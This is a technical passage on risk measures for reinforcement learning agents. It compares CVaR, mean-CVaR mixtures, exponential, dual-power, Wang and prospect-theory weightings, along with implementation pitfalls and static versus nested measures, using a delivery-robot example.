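The contributions sum to 9.8, which is also the average of the mean, 83.6, and CVaR at 0.1, -64. The weights in this average can be recovered from the spectrum. The spectrum drops by 5 at u = 0.1, so the weight on CVaR is the area of a strip of height 5 and length 0.1, which is 0.5. The remaining strip has height 0.5 and length 1, so the weight on the mean is also 0.5.

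### Where the descriptions part company

Distortion risk measures are the widest of the three families because a distortion function g need not be concave. Wirch and Hardy (2006) prove in *Distortion risk measures. Coherence and stochastic dominance* that a distortion risk measure is coherent if and only if g is concave.

Subadditivity can fail when better outcomes get more weight than worse ones. Suppose g gives the worse half of outcomes a weight of 0.4 and the better half 0.6. Wet and dry days are equally likely. One robot earns 0 on a wet day and 10 on a dry day, and another earns 10 on a wet day and 0 on a dry day. Each robot alone is worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6. Together they earn 10 whatever the weather, so the pair is worth 10, but subadditivity requires at least 12. Acerbi's proof uses the same kind of swap between any two neighbouring slices of the distribution where the better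 slice has the larger weight.

VaR is an incoherent distortion measure because its g is not concave. The function stays at 0 until p reaches alpha and then jumps to 1, which puts all the weight on a single quantile. The S-shaped CPW curve, which psychologists fitted to human choices, is not concave either.

Coherent measures, on the other hand, need not reduce to a single curve. Kusuoka proved in 2001, under some technical conditions which *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (2026) sets out, that every law-invariant coherent measure takes the most pessimistic value over a set of CVaR mixtures. With returns,

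ρ(Z) = min over mixtures m in M of ∫ CVaR_a(Z) m(da)

*Risk-Averse Stochastic Convex Bandit* (2018) states that one mixture is enough if and only if the measure is also comonotone additive. *Uniqueness of Kusuoka Representations* (2012) states that this mixture is then unique. Requiring comonotone additivity therefore gives the designer one fixed curve, whereas without it the curve may change with the policy being evaluated.

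Entropic VaR is an example of the second kind. Its set contains every non-increasing spectrum whose relative entropy from a flat spectrum is at most -log(alpha), and it scores each policy with the worst spectrum for that policy. *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"* (2015) derives this description but gives no explicit formula for the corresponding set of mixtures. Such a measure is legitimate, but it has no single curve that a designer could show the robot's owner for approval.

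The worst case is a smaller exception. Its g is 0 at p = 0 and 1 for every p above 0. This g is concave and the measure satisfies all six axioms, but Acerbi's definition excludes it because no ordinary function φ can put all the weight on a single point. Apart from measures whose g jumps at zero, the spectral measures, the concave distortion measures and the single CVaR mixtures are the same family. *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* (2021) identifies this family with the coherent, law-invariant and comonotone measures that meet a mild continuity condition. According to *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017), Kusuoka derived the family from axioms, and Acerbi independently built it by combining simpler measures.

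Majumdar and Pavone use "distortion risk metrics" only for coherent distortion risk measures, while other authors also include VaR, which is not coherent.

### The candidates

For any distortion function, the value of policy A comes to

100 - 60·g(0.10) - 1040·g(0.01)

The robot starts from 100, loses 60 if it meets a delay or worse, and loses another 1040 if it crashes. Only two points on the curve matter, so the candidates are easy to compare.

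**CVaR**, whose parameter is the risk level α, has g(p) = min(p/α, 1), which rises linearly to 1 at p = α and stays there. Its spectrum is 1/α for p below α and 0 above it.

**Mean-CVaR mixtures** have g(p) = (1 - w)p + w·min(p/α, 1), where w is the share given to CVaR. The curve is a steep straight line up to α and a shallower one after it. Including CVaR at more than one level adds more straight segments. One spectrum in *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) puts a share of 0.2 on CVaR at 0.1, 0.3 on CVaR at 0.6 and 0.5 on the mean. Under this spectrum, policy A has a value of 50.8.

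**The exponential spectrum** is φ(u) = k·exp(-ku)/(1 - exp(-k)), which gives g(p) = (1 - exp(-kp))/(1 - exp(-k)). Each equal step up the ranking reduces the weight by the same factor. With k = 4, moving up ten percentage points cuts the weight by about a third, and the best outcome still gets a weight of 0.07. As k approaches 0, the measure becomes the mean. Moghimi and Ku call it the exponential risk measure and abbreviate it ERM, so it is easy to confuse with the entropic measure of the previous section. Unlike the exponential risk measure, the entropic measure applies an exponential to the size of the return rather than its rank, and it is not coherent.

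**Dual power** has g(p) = 1 - (1 - p)^ν and φ(u) = ν(1 - u)^(ν - 1), with ν ≥ 1. At ν = 2, the spectrum falls in a straight line from 2 at the worst outcome to 0 at the best. When ν is a whole number, the measure is the expected return of the worst of ν independent episodes. For example, two trips on the short route include at least one crash with probability 1 - 0.99² = 0.0199, which is g(0.01) at ν = 2.

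**The Wang transform** is g(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + λ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. *A Class of Distortion Operators For Pricing Financial and Insurance Risks* (Wang, 1999) proposed it to price insurance and assets with one formula. The transform converts each cumulative probability to a standard normal quantile, adds λ, and converts the result back to a probability. Its spectrum is exp(-λx - λ²/2), with x = Φ⁻¹(u). For λ = 0.5, the weight is 0.88 at the median, falls towards 0 for the best outcomes, and grows without limit towards the worst.

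If the return is normally distributed, Wang's measure equals the mean minus λ standard deviations. Returns with a rare crash are far from normal, and λ has no such simple interpretation for them. For example, policy A has a mean return of 83.6 and a standard deviation of 110.25. With λ = 0.5, the normal formula would give 83.6 - 55.1 = 28.5, but Wang's measure is 51.7.

| Measure | Setting | Weight on the crash | Weight on a delay or worse | Value of A | Largest multiplier |
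|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | none | 0.010 | 0.10 | 83.6 | 1 |
| Dual power | ν = 2 | 0.020 | 0.19 | 67.9 | 2 |
| Wang | λ = 0.5 | 0.034 | 0.22 | 51.7 | none |
| Exponential | k = 4 | 0.040 | 0.34 | 38.3 | 4.1 |
| Half mean, half CVaR | α = 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.55 | 9.8 | 5.5 |
| CVaR | α = 0.1 | 0.100 | 1.00 | -64 | 10 |

Policy B, the slow route, is worth 80 under every measure, so every agent except the one that maximises the mean takes it. If the slow route returned 60, the dual-power agent would choose the short route instead.

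The order of the rows depends as much on the settings as on the families. For example, policy A is worth 67.2 under CVaR at 0.5, almost the same as under dual power at 2. Isolating the effect of the family requires matching the settings first.

### How much a rare disaster can count

The last column of the table gives the largest factor by which each measure can multiply an outcome's probability. The multiplier for the worst fraction p of outcomes is g(p)/p, the average height of the spectrum between 0 and p. Since the spectrum never rises, this average cannot exceed φ(0), which is 1/α for CVaR, 1 - w + w/α for the mixture, k/(1 - exp(-k)) for the exponential spectrum and ν for dual power. An agent with one of these objectives therefore acts as if an event were at most that many times as likely as it is in the model, however rare or terrible the event is.

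The Wang transform has no cap, because φ(0) is infinite, but its multiplier grows slowly as events get rarer. With λ = 0.5, it is 3.4 for an event of probability 1%, 4.8 for one in a thousand, 6.4 for one in ten thousand and 10.5 for one in a million. CVaR at 0.1 multiplies all of these by 10, so at these settings the Wang agent is more cautious than the CVaR agent only about events as rare as one in a million. The lack of a cap matters only far into the tail, so a designer whose worst realistic event happens once in a thousand episodes may never see its effect.

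Proportional hazards, an older distortion from insurance, uses g(p) = p^β with β between 0 and 1. Its multiplier also has no cap, and it grows much faster as events become rarer. At β = 0.5, the multiplier is 10 for an event with a probability of 1% and 1,000 for one with a probability of one in a million.

The next table uses settings that all value policy A at about 52. It then changes the crash to one that happens once in a million trips and returns minus ten million. The expected loss from crashes is still about 10 per trip, and the chance of a delay is still 9%.

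| Measure | Setting | Value of A | Value with the rarer, larger crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | α = 0.34 | 52 | 55 |
| Mean with CVaR at 0.1 | w = 0.216 | 52 | 55 |
| Dual power | ν = 3.08 | 52 | 54 |
| Exponential | k = 2.97 | 52 | 54 |
| Wang | λ = 0.5 | 52 | -17 |
| Proportional hazards | β = 0.725 | 52 | -357 |

The values of the four capped measures barely change. An agent using any of them would still send the robot out rather than leave it in the depot for a return of 0, but the Wang agent would keep it there. Whether a measure has a cap therefore greatly affects how the agent treats a rare disaster, while the choice among capped families makes little difference once their settings are chosen to agree on a more frequent one.

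The right behaviour depends on what the disaster is. If a crash costs money and an insurer covers it, events with the same expected loss are roughly equally bad however often they happen, and a cap does no harm. If the ten million stands for deaths or the end of the company, many owners would want the agent to treat it as worse than a thousand small accidents, and a capped measure cannot represent that preference at a fixed setting. The drawback of the uncapped measure is its dependence on a probability that nobody can estimate well. If the true probability is two in a million instead of one, the Wang value falls by about another 90 points, while CVaR at 0.34 falls by 29.

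Evidence from insurance markets suggests that even Wang's transform can give such events too little weight. Wang (2002), in *A Universal Framework for Pricing Financial and Insurance Risks*, reports that it could not explain the yields on corporate bonds or on catastrophe bonds, whose holders lose money when a disaster strikes. To allow for uncertainty about the probabilities, he replaced the outer Φ with the Student-t distribution, which has fatter tails, and got a very good fit. With λ = 0.5 and five degrees of freedom, this version multiplies the probability of a one-in-a-million event by about 4,000. But because the Student-t distribution has fat tails at both ends, it also raises the weight of the very best outcomes. The curve is therefore no longer concave, so an agent's objective built on it would not be coherent.

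In training, a program that estimates the measure from N sampled returns can give the worst sample a weight of at most g(1/N), so with a thousand samples the Wang multiplier cannot exceed 4.8. An event that never appears in the samples gets no weight. Some algorithms also require a bounded spectrum. The method in *Policy Gradient Methods for Distortion Risk Measures* (Vijayan and Prashanth, 2021) improves a policy by estimating the gradient of the objective from a batch of episodes, and the paper's bound on the squared error of that estimate grows with the square of the steepest slope of g. That slope is infinite for the Wang transform, so the guarantee does not apply. The guarantee also excludes CVaR, because it requires g to be smooth and CVaR's g has a corner. Dual power and the exponential spectrum meet both conditions.

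### What happens above the cut-off

CVaR differs most from the other measures at the good end of the distribution. The two changes to policy A below use the settings from the table of candidates. The first raises the ordinary return from 100 to 110. The second replaces the ordinary return of 100 with an equal chance of 50 or 150, which leaves the mean unchanged.

| Measure | Change in value: 100 becomes 110 | Change in value: 100 becomes 50 or 150 |
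|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half mean, half CVaR at 0.1 | +4.5 | 0 |
| Exponential, k = 4 | +6.6 | -23.8 |
| Dual power, ν = 2 | +8.1 | -20.3 |
| Wang, λ = 0.5 | +7.8 | -12.6 |

Moghimi and Ku attribute part of the trouble with training on CVaR to the fact that it ignores improvements in ordinary episodes, a problem Greenberg and colleagues named "blindness to success" in 2022. Moghimi and Ku address this by giving the mean some weight. Vijayan and Prashanth object that CVaR ignores outcomes above the cut-off and treats all those below it alike. CVaR does give equal weight to a delay and a crash in the worst tenth, but the crash lowers the average much more because its return is much lower.

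The right-hand column separates the mixture from the smooth curves. Wirch and Hardy prove that a strictly concave g, one with no straight stretches, is necessary and sufficient for strict consistency with second-order stochastic dominance. Strict consistency means that if every risk-averse expected-utility maximiser would prefer one return to another, the measure gives the first a strictly higher value. The curves for CVaR and its mixtures with the mean have straight stretches, so these measures can give two policies the same value when one only adds spread within such a stretch.

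For many agents that is the better behaviour, though a theorist may count it as a defect. The owner of a delivery robot worries about crashes and does not much care whether ordinary trips earn 100 each or vary between 50 and 150. The exponential agent deducts 23.8 points for such variation, more than half of the 38.3 at which it values policy A, and will accept a lower mean to avoid it. A mean-CVaR mixture lets the designer make the agent cautious about the tail and neutral about variation above it. The smooth curves fit better where variation is itself harmful, as it is for an investor living off the returns or a patient whose dose must stay steady.

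Acerbi saw no financial argument for any particular spectrum and left the choice to the investor's own attitude to risk. That still holds for agents, except that a designer, unlike an abstract investor, usually knows where acceptable variation ends and damage begins. If there is such a line, a curve with a corner at that point represents it more directly than a smooth one.

### Putting the weights into code

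Computing the risk measure from N sampled returns takes a sort and a weighted sum. Acerbi shows that the result is coherent for every N if the weights are non-negative, add up to 1 and never increase from the worst sample to the best. He proposes setting the i-th weight to the spectrum's value at i/N, then rescaling the weights to add up to 1. This gives the tail too little weight when the spectrum is steep. With λ = 0.5 and N = 100, the worst sample gets a weight of about 0.029 instead of 0.034. Using g(i/N) - g((i - 1)/N) as the i-th weight avoids this error and needs no rescaling.

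A concave distortion measure can be computed by sorting outcomes and weighting them, so the designer gets the worst-case interpretation of coherent measures without searching for the worst model. Queeney and Benosman (2023) use this in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They apply a coherent distortion measure to the agent's uncertainty about how the environment responds, and prove that this is equivalent to planning against a set of adverse distributions over models.

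Quantile networks like that of Dabney and colleagues use a sampling map, the inverse of g. The program draws numbers τ uniformly between 0 and 1, passes each through the map, and averages the quantiles at the resulting levels. For CVaR the map is ατ, for dual power it is 1 - (1 - τ)^(1/ν), and for the Wang transform it is Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) - λ). Dabney and colleagues write the Wang map with a plus sign and a parameter η, so a cautious agent needs a negative η. A designer who enters 0.5 instead of -0.5 gets an agent that values policy A at 95.3, above its mean, and sends the robot down the short route. Dabney and colleagues also equate the sampled average with an integral that weights the quantiles by the map, when it should use the map's inverse. As printed, the integral for CVaR at 0.1 would give a tenth of the mean.

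Papers that start from losses cause the same reversal. Wang notes that λ changes sign when an asset becomes a liability. Vijayan and Prashanth maximise a distortion of reward but apply g to the probability of exceeding each reward level, so a concave g in their formula adds weight to the good outcomes. Dual power with exponent 2 then gives the mean of the better of two episodes, which is 99.3 for policy A. The designer must replace g(s) with 1 - g(1 - s) to get a cautious agent from their formula. The designer can catch all of these errors by computing the value of a small gamble like policy A by hand and comparing it with the program's output, since a cautious measure never returns more than the mean.

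### Matching the measure to the task

| If the designer wants | Consider | Bear in mind |
|---|---|---|
| One number that is easy to explain, with only the worst cases counting | CVaR | The agent gains nothing from better ordinary episodes |
| Caution about damage and neutrality about ordinary variation | Mean-CVaR mixture | Two numbers to set, w and α |
| Caution that fades smoothly up the whole ranking | Exponential spectrum | Penalises harmless variation; capped at about k for larger k |
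| Mild caution with a plain meaning | Dual power with a whole-number ν | Multiplies a rare disaster by at most ν |
| More weight on disasters the rarer they are | Wang transform | Relies on probabilities that data rarely pin down; sign errors are common |

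## Using probability weightings drawn from human choices

The weightings so far come from finance, insurance and mathematics. Psychologists derived another by fitting a curve to people's choices between gambles. Reinforcement learning papers call it cumulative probability weighting (CPW) and usually list it beside CVaR and the Wang transform. Unlike those two at their cautious settings, CPW adds weight to the best outcomes as well as the worst. The same published formula can make an agent strongly avoid a crash or almost ignore it, depending on where the program applies the formula.

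### The Allais paradox and Yaari's dual theory

An expected-utility maximiser assigns a utility to each amount of money and picks the gamble with the highest average utility. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published two pairs of gambles that many people answer in a way that no such maximiser could. In the usual dollar version, the payoffs are:

| | 89% chance | 10% chance | 1% chance |
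|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 1B | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Gamble 2A | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 2B | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A. If the utility of $0 is 0 and the utility of $1 million is 1, preferring 1A means that the utility of $5 million is below 1.1, and preferring 2B means that it is above 1.1.

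These choices violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory. The axiom requires someone who prefers gamble X to gamble Y to keep that preference when both have the same chance of being replaced by a third gamble Z. In Allais's table, the first column is the same for both gambles in a pair, so it should not affect the choice.

In 1987 Menahem Yaari replaced the independence axiom of expected utility with a condition on payoffs. Dabney and colleagues explain that, under this condition, a preference for X over Y must still hold when the quantiles of each are averaged with those of a third gamble. An agent that meets the condition counts money at face value and applies a curve to the probabilities. Expected utility instead applies a curve to money and leaves the probabilities unchanged, which is why Yaari called his theory dual. His curve is the distortion function of the previous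 section, and *Distortion risk measures of step-weighted distribution* (2026) traces Wang's family of measures back to it.

Dual power with exponent 3, which values a gamble at the expected result of the worst of three draws, reproduces both of the common Allais choices. It values 1A at $1,000,000 and 1B at about $974,000, and it values 2A at $1,331 and 2B at $5,000. No utility function can rank 1A above 1B and also 2B above 2A, although Dabney and colleagues describe utility functions and distortions as fundamentally equivalent approaches to risk. Dual power is also coherent, so the Allais paradox alone is no reason to adopt an incoherent curve.

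### The curve and its parameter

Yaari's theory leaves the shape of the curve open. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed one in 1992, as part of a model of human choice called cumulative prospect theory:

w(p) = p^η / (p^η + (1 - p)^η)^(1/η)

At η = 1 the formula returns p unchanged. For the values below 1 that researchers have fitted to people's choices, the curve is steep near 0, flatter in the middle and steep again near 1. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. Most reinforcement learning papers use 0.71, which Dabney and colleagues credit to a 1996 paper by Wu and Gonzalez.

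For gains, prospect theory adds up probabilities starting from the best outcome, so the 10% chance of $5 million gets the weight w(0.10), which is 16.6% at η = 0.71. Both common Allais choices are then consistent with any utility of $5 million between about 1.06 and 1.29.

### Why the measure is not coherent

Suppose a designer uses CPW(0.71) as a distortion function g, counting from the worst outcome as in the previous section. The worst tenth of outcomes gets 16.6% of the weight, the middle 80% gets 62.3%, and the best tenth gets 21.2%. The curve is concave at first and then convex. Vijayan and Prashanth point out that the distortion in prospect theory is neither concave nor convex, and that the resulting measure is therefore not coherent.

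CPW(0.71) violates subadditivity. It satisfies monotonicity, translation invariance and positive homogeneity because it is still a weighted average of quantiles with no negative weights. It gives the better half of outcomes a weight of 0.54, so each of the two earlier robots that earn 10 in only one kind of weather is worth 5.4. Subadditivity requires the pair to be worth at least 10.8, but it is worth only 10.

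A designer who wanted a cautious agent would notice the problem sooner in the agent's preference for gambles. The agent values a coin flip for 0 or 200 at about 108, so it prefers the flip to a certain 100. Similarly, a third delivery route might return 75 on 99% of trips and 475 on the remaining 1%. The route's mean return is 79, less than the certain 80 of policy B, but the agent values the route at 94.5 because it gives the best 1% of outcomes a weight of 4.9%.

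### What full prospect theory adds

CPW is one part of prospect theory, which also has a reference point that divides outcomes into gains and losses, and a value function that is steeper for losses than for gains. This difference in steepness is called loss aversion, and Tversky and Kahneman estimated that losses count about 2.25 times as much as equal gains. The theory weights gains and losses separately, accumulating probabilities from the best outcome for gains and from the worst for losses. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains agents on the full objective and treats distortion risk measures as special cases of it.

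CPW on its own satisfies translation invariance, but adding loss aversion breaks it. Suppose an agent leaves probabilities undistorted, multiplies losses by 2.25, and has a reference point of 0. It values a coin flip for 0 or 110 at 55, so it prefers the flip to a certain 50. If the agent must also pay a fixed fee of 50 whichever option it takes, the certain option pays 0 and the flip pays -50 or 60, which is worth 30 - 56.25 = -26.25, so the agent now prefers the certain option. Subtracting a constant from every episode's reward would have the same effect, so anyone using the full theory has to choose the reference point before training starts.

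An agent that applies CPW to raw returns has no reference point and no loss aversion. *RiskQ* (Shen, Ma and colleagues, 2023), a paper on teams of cooperating agents, states that a parameter of 0.71 matches human decision preference. This can be true only of the probability weighting, because in prospect theory people also treat losses differently from gains.

### One formula, three agents

A program can use the CPW formula as either a distortion function or a sampling map, which are inverses of each other. As a distortion function, CPW(0.71) gives the worst 1% of outcomes a weight of 3.6%.

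Dabney and colleagues apply the formula to each τ they sample. When their program draws τ = 0.01, it looks up the 3.6% quantile instead of the 1% quantile. It reaches the worst 1% of outcomes only when CPW(τ) is below 0.01, which happens when τ is below about 0.0016, so the weight of the worst 1% falls to about 0.16%.

Vijayan and Prashanth instead count probability from the best outcome, as does Rawat, who draws quantile levels τ from the density h'(1 - τ), where h is the distortion function. The previous section's conversion, 1 - g(1 - s), turns either kind of curve into the other, and *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the result the dual distortion. The table applies all three uses to policy A, the robot's short route. Its figures are calculated from the published formula and do not appear in any of these papers.

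| Use of CPW(0.71) | Weight of worst 1% | Weight of worst 10% | Weight of best 1% | Value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion function, counted from the worst outcome | 3.6% | 16.6% | 4.9% | 52.2 |
| Distortion function, counted from the best outcome | 4.9% | 21.2% | 3.6% | 36.6 |
| Sampling map | 0.16% | 4.5% | 0.10% | 95.7 |

Policy A, the short route, has a mean of 83.6, and policy B, the slow route, is worth 80. The robot takes the slow route under either distortion, but under the sampling map it takes the short route and values it above its mean. The gap widens for rarer events. For a one-in-a-million disaster, the distortion counted from the worst outcome multiplies the probability by about 55, while the sampling map divides it by about 280. If the crash is the rarer and larger one from the previous section, which returns minus ten million once in a million trips, an agent using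 that distortion values the short route at about -459, and one using the sampling map values it at about 98.

Dabney and colleagues correctly say that CPW(0.71) reduces the impact of the tails, and their CPW(0.71) agent scored much like an ordinary agent in most of their Atari games. But they also repeat the rule that a concave curve is risk-averse. The rule holds for distortion functions, but the reverse is true for sampling maps because the inverse of a concave curve is convex. Their own risk-averse power formula, 1 - (1 - τ)^(1/(1 + |η|)), is convex. *Noise Distribution Decomposition based Multi-Agent Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) copies the rule, again alongside formulas for remapping quantiles.

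Shen and colleagues define CPW as a distortion function and weight each quantile by the curve's slope. Under this definition, an agent labelled CPW(0.71) gives the worst 1% of outcomes about 23 times as much weight as an agent with the same label in Dabney and colleagues' paper. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) removes the ambiguity by writing every formula explicitly as an inverse distortion, but its entry for CPW mistakenly prints the Wang formula. A programmer who copied that formula and entered 0.71 would get an agent that favours good outcomes throughout and values policy A at 97.4. The paper's experiments do not include CPW, so the misprint does not affect its results.

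The sign error that the previous section described for the Wang transform has the same cause. Inverting a Wang curve means subtracting λ instead of adding it, so the inverse is the Wang curve with parameter −λ. Shen and colleagues and *Robust Dynamic Bus Control* (2021), a paper on keeping buses evenly spaced, use the curve as a distortion function and correctly call positive values risk-averse. Zhou and colleagues use it as a sampling map and, also correctly, call negative values risk-averse.

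CPW has no sign to check, because its parameter should be 0.71 whether the curve is used to weight probabilities or as a sampling map. The previous section's test, that a cautious measure never returns more than the mean, doesn't help either, since a correct implementation of CPW can exceed the mean. A better test is a gamble that returns -1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0. If the designer wants the human weighting counted from the worst outcome, the program should return about -0.036. A result near -0.0016 means that the program is using the curve as a sampling map. The programmer can fix this by inverting the curve numerically, since it has no simple inverse formula, or by sorting the sampled returns and weighting them by differences of g, as in the previous section.

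### Whether an agent should copy human weighting

One reason to copy the human weighting curve is that it reflects what people want. A homeowner who pays more for fire insurance than her expected loss shows that a small chance of fire matters to her more than its effect on the average. An agent managing her money to maximise its expected value would cancel the policy. If the agent is supposed to act for her, her choices seem a better guide than a theorist's axioms.

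A curve fitted to a group may not describe any individual in it. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, reanalysed the choices of 792 people in a 200-round game with two decisions per round and drifting reward probabilities. They compared a model in which players maximise the mean with one in which they maximise CVaR at a personal risk level, alpha. The CVaR model fitted slightly better on average, but was the better model for only 40.2% of players. Many of those players had an alpha below 0.2, which indicates strong risk aversion. Under the mean-maximising model, some of their caution had appeared as slow learning or a habit of repeating choices, so the risk attitude a designer infers from behaviour depends on the model used.

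Others see the weighting as a bias that a machine should correct. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* describes it as a human tendency to overestimate the probability of rare events. If people treat 1% as 3.6% because they misjudge it, an agent with accurate probabilities has no reason to do the same. But participants in the classic experiments read the exact probabilities before choosing, so they could believe that a loss had a 1% chance and still give it more than 1% weight in their decision.

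The statistician Leonard Savage gave a better argument for the bias view. He first made the usual Allais choices himself, then rewrote the gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under either gamble in a pair, so he concluded that only the first eleven should matter, and he changed his mind. But Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that many people kept violating the axiom behind his argument after reading an explanation of it.

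Savage's tickets also illustrate a practical problem. The dual-power agent with exponent 3 chooses gamble 1A, the certain million. If it then learns that its ticket is one of the first eleven, gamble 1B becomes a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million, which the agent values at about $3.76 million, so it would pay to switch. If it learns that its ticket is any other, the two gambles pay the same. The agent therefore turns down 1B in advance, even though it would not strictly prefer 1A after learning whether its ticket was among the first eleven.

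CPW's violation of independence is a serious objection to it, but every distortion measure except the mean also violates independence, including coherent ones such as CVaR. A designer who has already accepted CVaR needs a different reason to reject CPW, and the obvious one is the extra weight CPW gives to the best outcomes.

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends violations of independence as rational. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she proposes risk-weighted expected utility, which ranks outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ:

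REU = u(x₁) + sum over i ≥ 2 of r(P(xᵢ or better)) · (u(xᵢ) - u(xᵢ₋₁))

Here u is the utility of an outcome and r is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each gain in utility from one outcome to the next better one, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least as well as the better outcome. A convex r makes the agent cautious. With r(p) = p² and utility equal to money, policy A is worth -1000 + 0.9801 × 1040 + 0.81 × 60 = 67.9, the same as under dual power with exponent 2.

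Buchak argues that two people can agree about how good and how likely each outcome is, yet reasonably disagree about how far a chance of something better makes up for a risk of something worse. Someone who faces a gamble once gets a single outcome and need not judge the gamble by its average over many imagined repetitions.

Critics reply that many gambles do repeat. Over ten thousand independent trips, the short route has about a 99.9% chance of earning more in total than the slow one. Yet an agent with r(p) = p² that assesses each trip separately always refuses the short route, because it values that route at 67.9 and the slow one at 80. Buchak's defenders can answer that the agent should assess the whole series as one gamble. It would then take the short route, which it would value at about 830,000, compared with 800,000 for the slow one. This is a good answer, but it makes the agent's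 behaviour depend on how many trips it assesses together.

However, Buchak's theory doesn't support 0.71 in particular. It lets each person have her own r, so it gives no special reason to use a laboratory average, and when an agent acts for several people, somebody must still decide whose r it should use. The human curve is therefore most clearly useful for prediction. A program that has to anticipate how drivers or customers will respond to risk should model both their weighting and their loss aversion, whether or not either is rational.

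For an agent that acts on its own choices, a designer who likes how humans treat losses can keep the lower part of the curve and replace the rest. The smallest concave function on or above CPW(0.71) follows it for roughly the worst 13% of outcomes, then rises in a straight line to 1, so every better outcome counts for about 0.93 of its probability. Policy A is still worth 52.2 under this coherent measure. The value of the coin flip for 0 or 200 falls from 108 to about 92, so the agent takes the certain 100 over it. The value of the route with the rare return of 475 falls from 94.5 to 78.7, so the agent takes the certain 80 over that route.

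## Deciding whether risk is measured over the episode or at each step

A weighting curve determines how an agent values one gamble, but most agents face a sequence of them. A static measure applies the curve once, to the total return of the episode, while a nested measure applies it at every step, to the value of what may follow. The same alpha can produce very different levels of caution under the two measures.

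Suppose a task has two steps that each fail independently with probability 0.1, and the agent loses 1 only if both fail, which happens in 1% of episodes. Static CVaR at 0.1 averages the return over the worst tenth of episodes. A tenth of those have a return of -1 and the rest have 0, so the CVaR is -0.1.

Nested CVaR at 0.1 is computed backwards from the last step. If the first step fails, the worst tenth of what can follow is the loss, so that position is worth -1. If the first step succeeds, the position is worth 0. The agent therefore starts with a 10% chance of reaching a position worth -1, and the worst tenth of that gamble is again -1, so it treats a loss with a 1% chance as certain.

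The first section's adversary can multiply a probability by at most 1/alpha, and the difference comes from where this limit applies. A static measure applies it to the probability of a whole episode, while a nested measure applies it at each step. Over n steps, the adversary under a nested measure can therefore multiply an episode's probability by up to (1/alpha)ⁿ, which is 100 here.

Choosing a milder alpha for each step doesn't solve this in general. Nested CVaR at 0.316, the square root of 0.1, gives -0.1 in this example. But if the 1% chance arose in a single step, nested CVaR would be -0.032, while static CVaR at 0.1 would still be -0.1. A nested measure depends on when the agent learns about the outcome, as well as on the distribution of the total return.

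| Task | Static CVaR at 0.1 | Nested CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps, each failing with probability 0.1; lose 1 if both fail | -0.1 | -1 |
| Ten steps, each failing with probability 0.1; lose 1 per failure | -2.85 | -10 |
| Ten steps with an equal chance of a crash, 1% in total; a crash costs 1000 and ends the episode | -100 | -96 |

*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* warns that a fixed level in a nested measure can make policies overly conservative. The second row is an extreme case, because the agent plans for ten failures in a row, which happen once in ten billion episodes. The warning doesn't apply to the third row, where one bad step is enough for a crash. The multipliers therefore don't compound, and the nested measure is slightly less cautious than the static one.

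### Time consistency

The usual argument for nested measures is that they are time consistent. As Majumdar and Pavone explain it, if one situation is less risky than another in every state the agent could be in at the next step, it should also be less risky now. The formal definition also requires the two situations to bring the same rewards in the meantime.

Static CVaR violates this condition. Majumdar and Pavone show this with a two-stage tree that has a single policy, a CVaR level of 2/3 and a threshold of zero for acceptable policies. The policy is acceptable in both states that can follow the first step, but unacceptable at the start. The invented returns below produce the same pattern. A robot learns at the depot gate whether it will work in the north or the south of the city, which are equally likely, and each area has three equally likely returns.

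| Where the robot is | Possible returns | CVaR at 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| North | -20, 22, 22 | 1 |
| South | -10, 12, 12 | 1 |
| Depot, before it knows | all six | -1.5 |

In the north, the worst two thirds of outcomes are -20 and one of the 22s, which average 1. From the depot, the worst two thirds are -20, -10, 12 and 12, which average -1.5 because neither 22 counts. An owner who insists on a value of at least zero would refuse the job at the depot, even though she knows she will want the job as soon as the robot reaches the gate, whichever way it is sent. Majumdar and Pavone add that inconsistency can lead a robot to seek losses, or to classify a plan as meeting a risk limit that it fails in every possible future.

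Inconsistency can also lead an agent to abandon its own plan. In an example from Gagne and Dayan, the first step returns 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a state B, where the agent chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that returns 1 with probability 0.9 and -2 with probability 0.1. At the start, CVaR at 0.1 is 0.7 for a plan to gamble in B and 0 for a plan to take the certain 0, so the agent plans to gamble. If it reaches B and applies CVaR at 0.1 afresh, the gamble is worth -2, so it takes the certain 0 instead. Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea (2023), in *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the same numbers, written as costs.

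The plan to gamble also depends on outcomes that can no longer happen once the agent is in B. Suppose the first step instead returned 2 with probability 0.81 and -3 with probability 0.09, and still led to B with probability 0.1. The -3 would then make up most of the worst tenth of outcomes, and the best plan in B would be to take the sure 0. Majumdar and Pavone think a robot's decisions should not depend on outcomes that can no longer happen, and they call this independence the local property.

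*Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) offers an informal test for inconsistency based on whether new information can change the agent's mind about the relative risk of its options. The test needs some care, because any sensible robot changes its ranking of two routes when it hears of an accident on one of them. The agent is inconsistent only when it foresaw the information, planned a response to it, and then wants a different response once the information arrives.

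### How nested measures work

For rewards R₀ to R_T, a nested measure has the form

R₀ + ρ(R₁ + ρ(R₂ + ... + ρ(R_T)))

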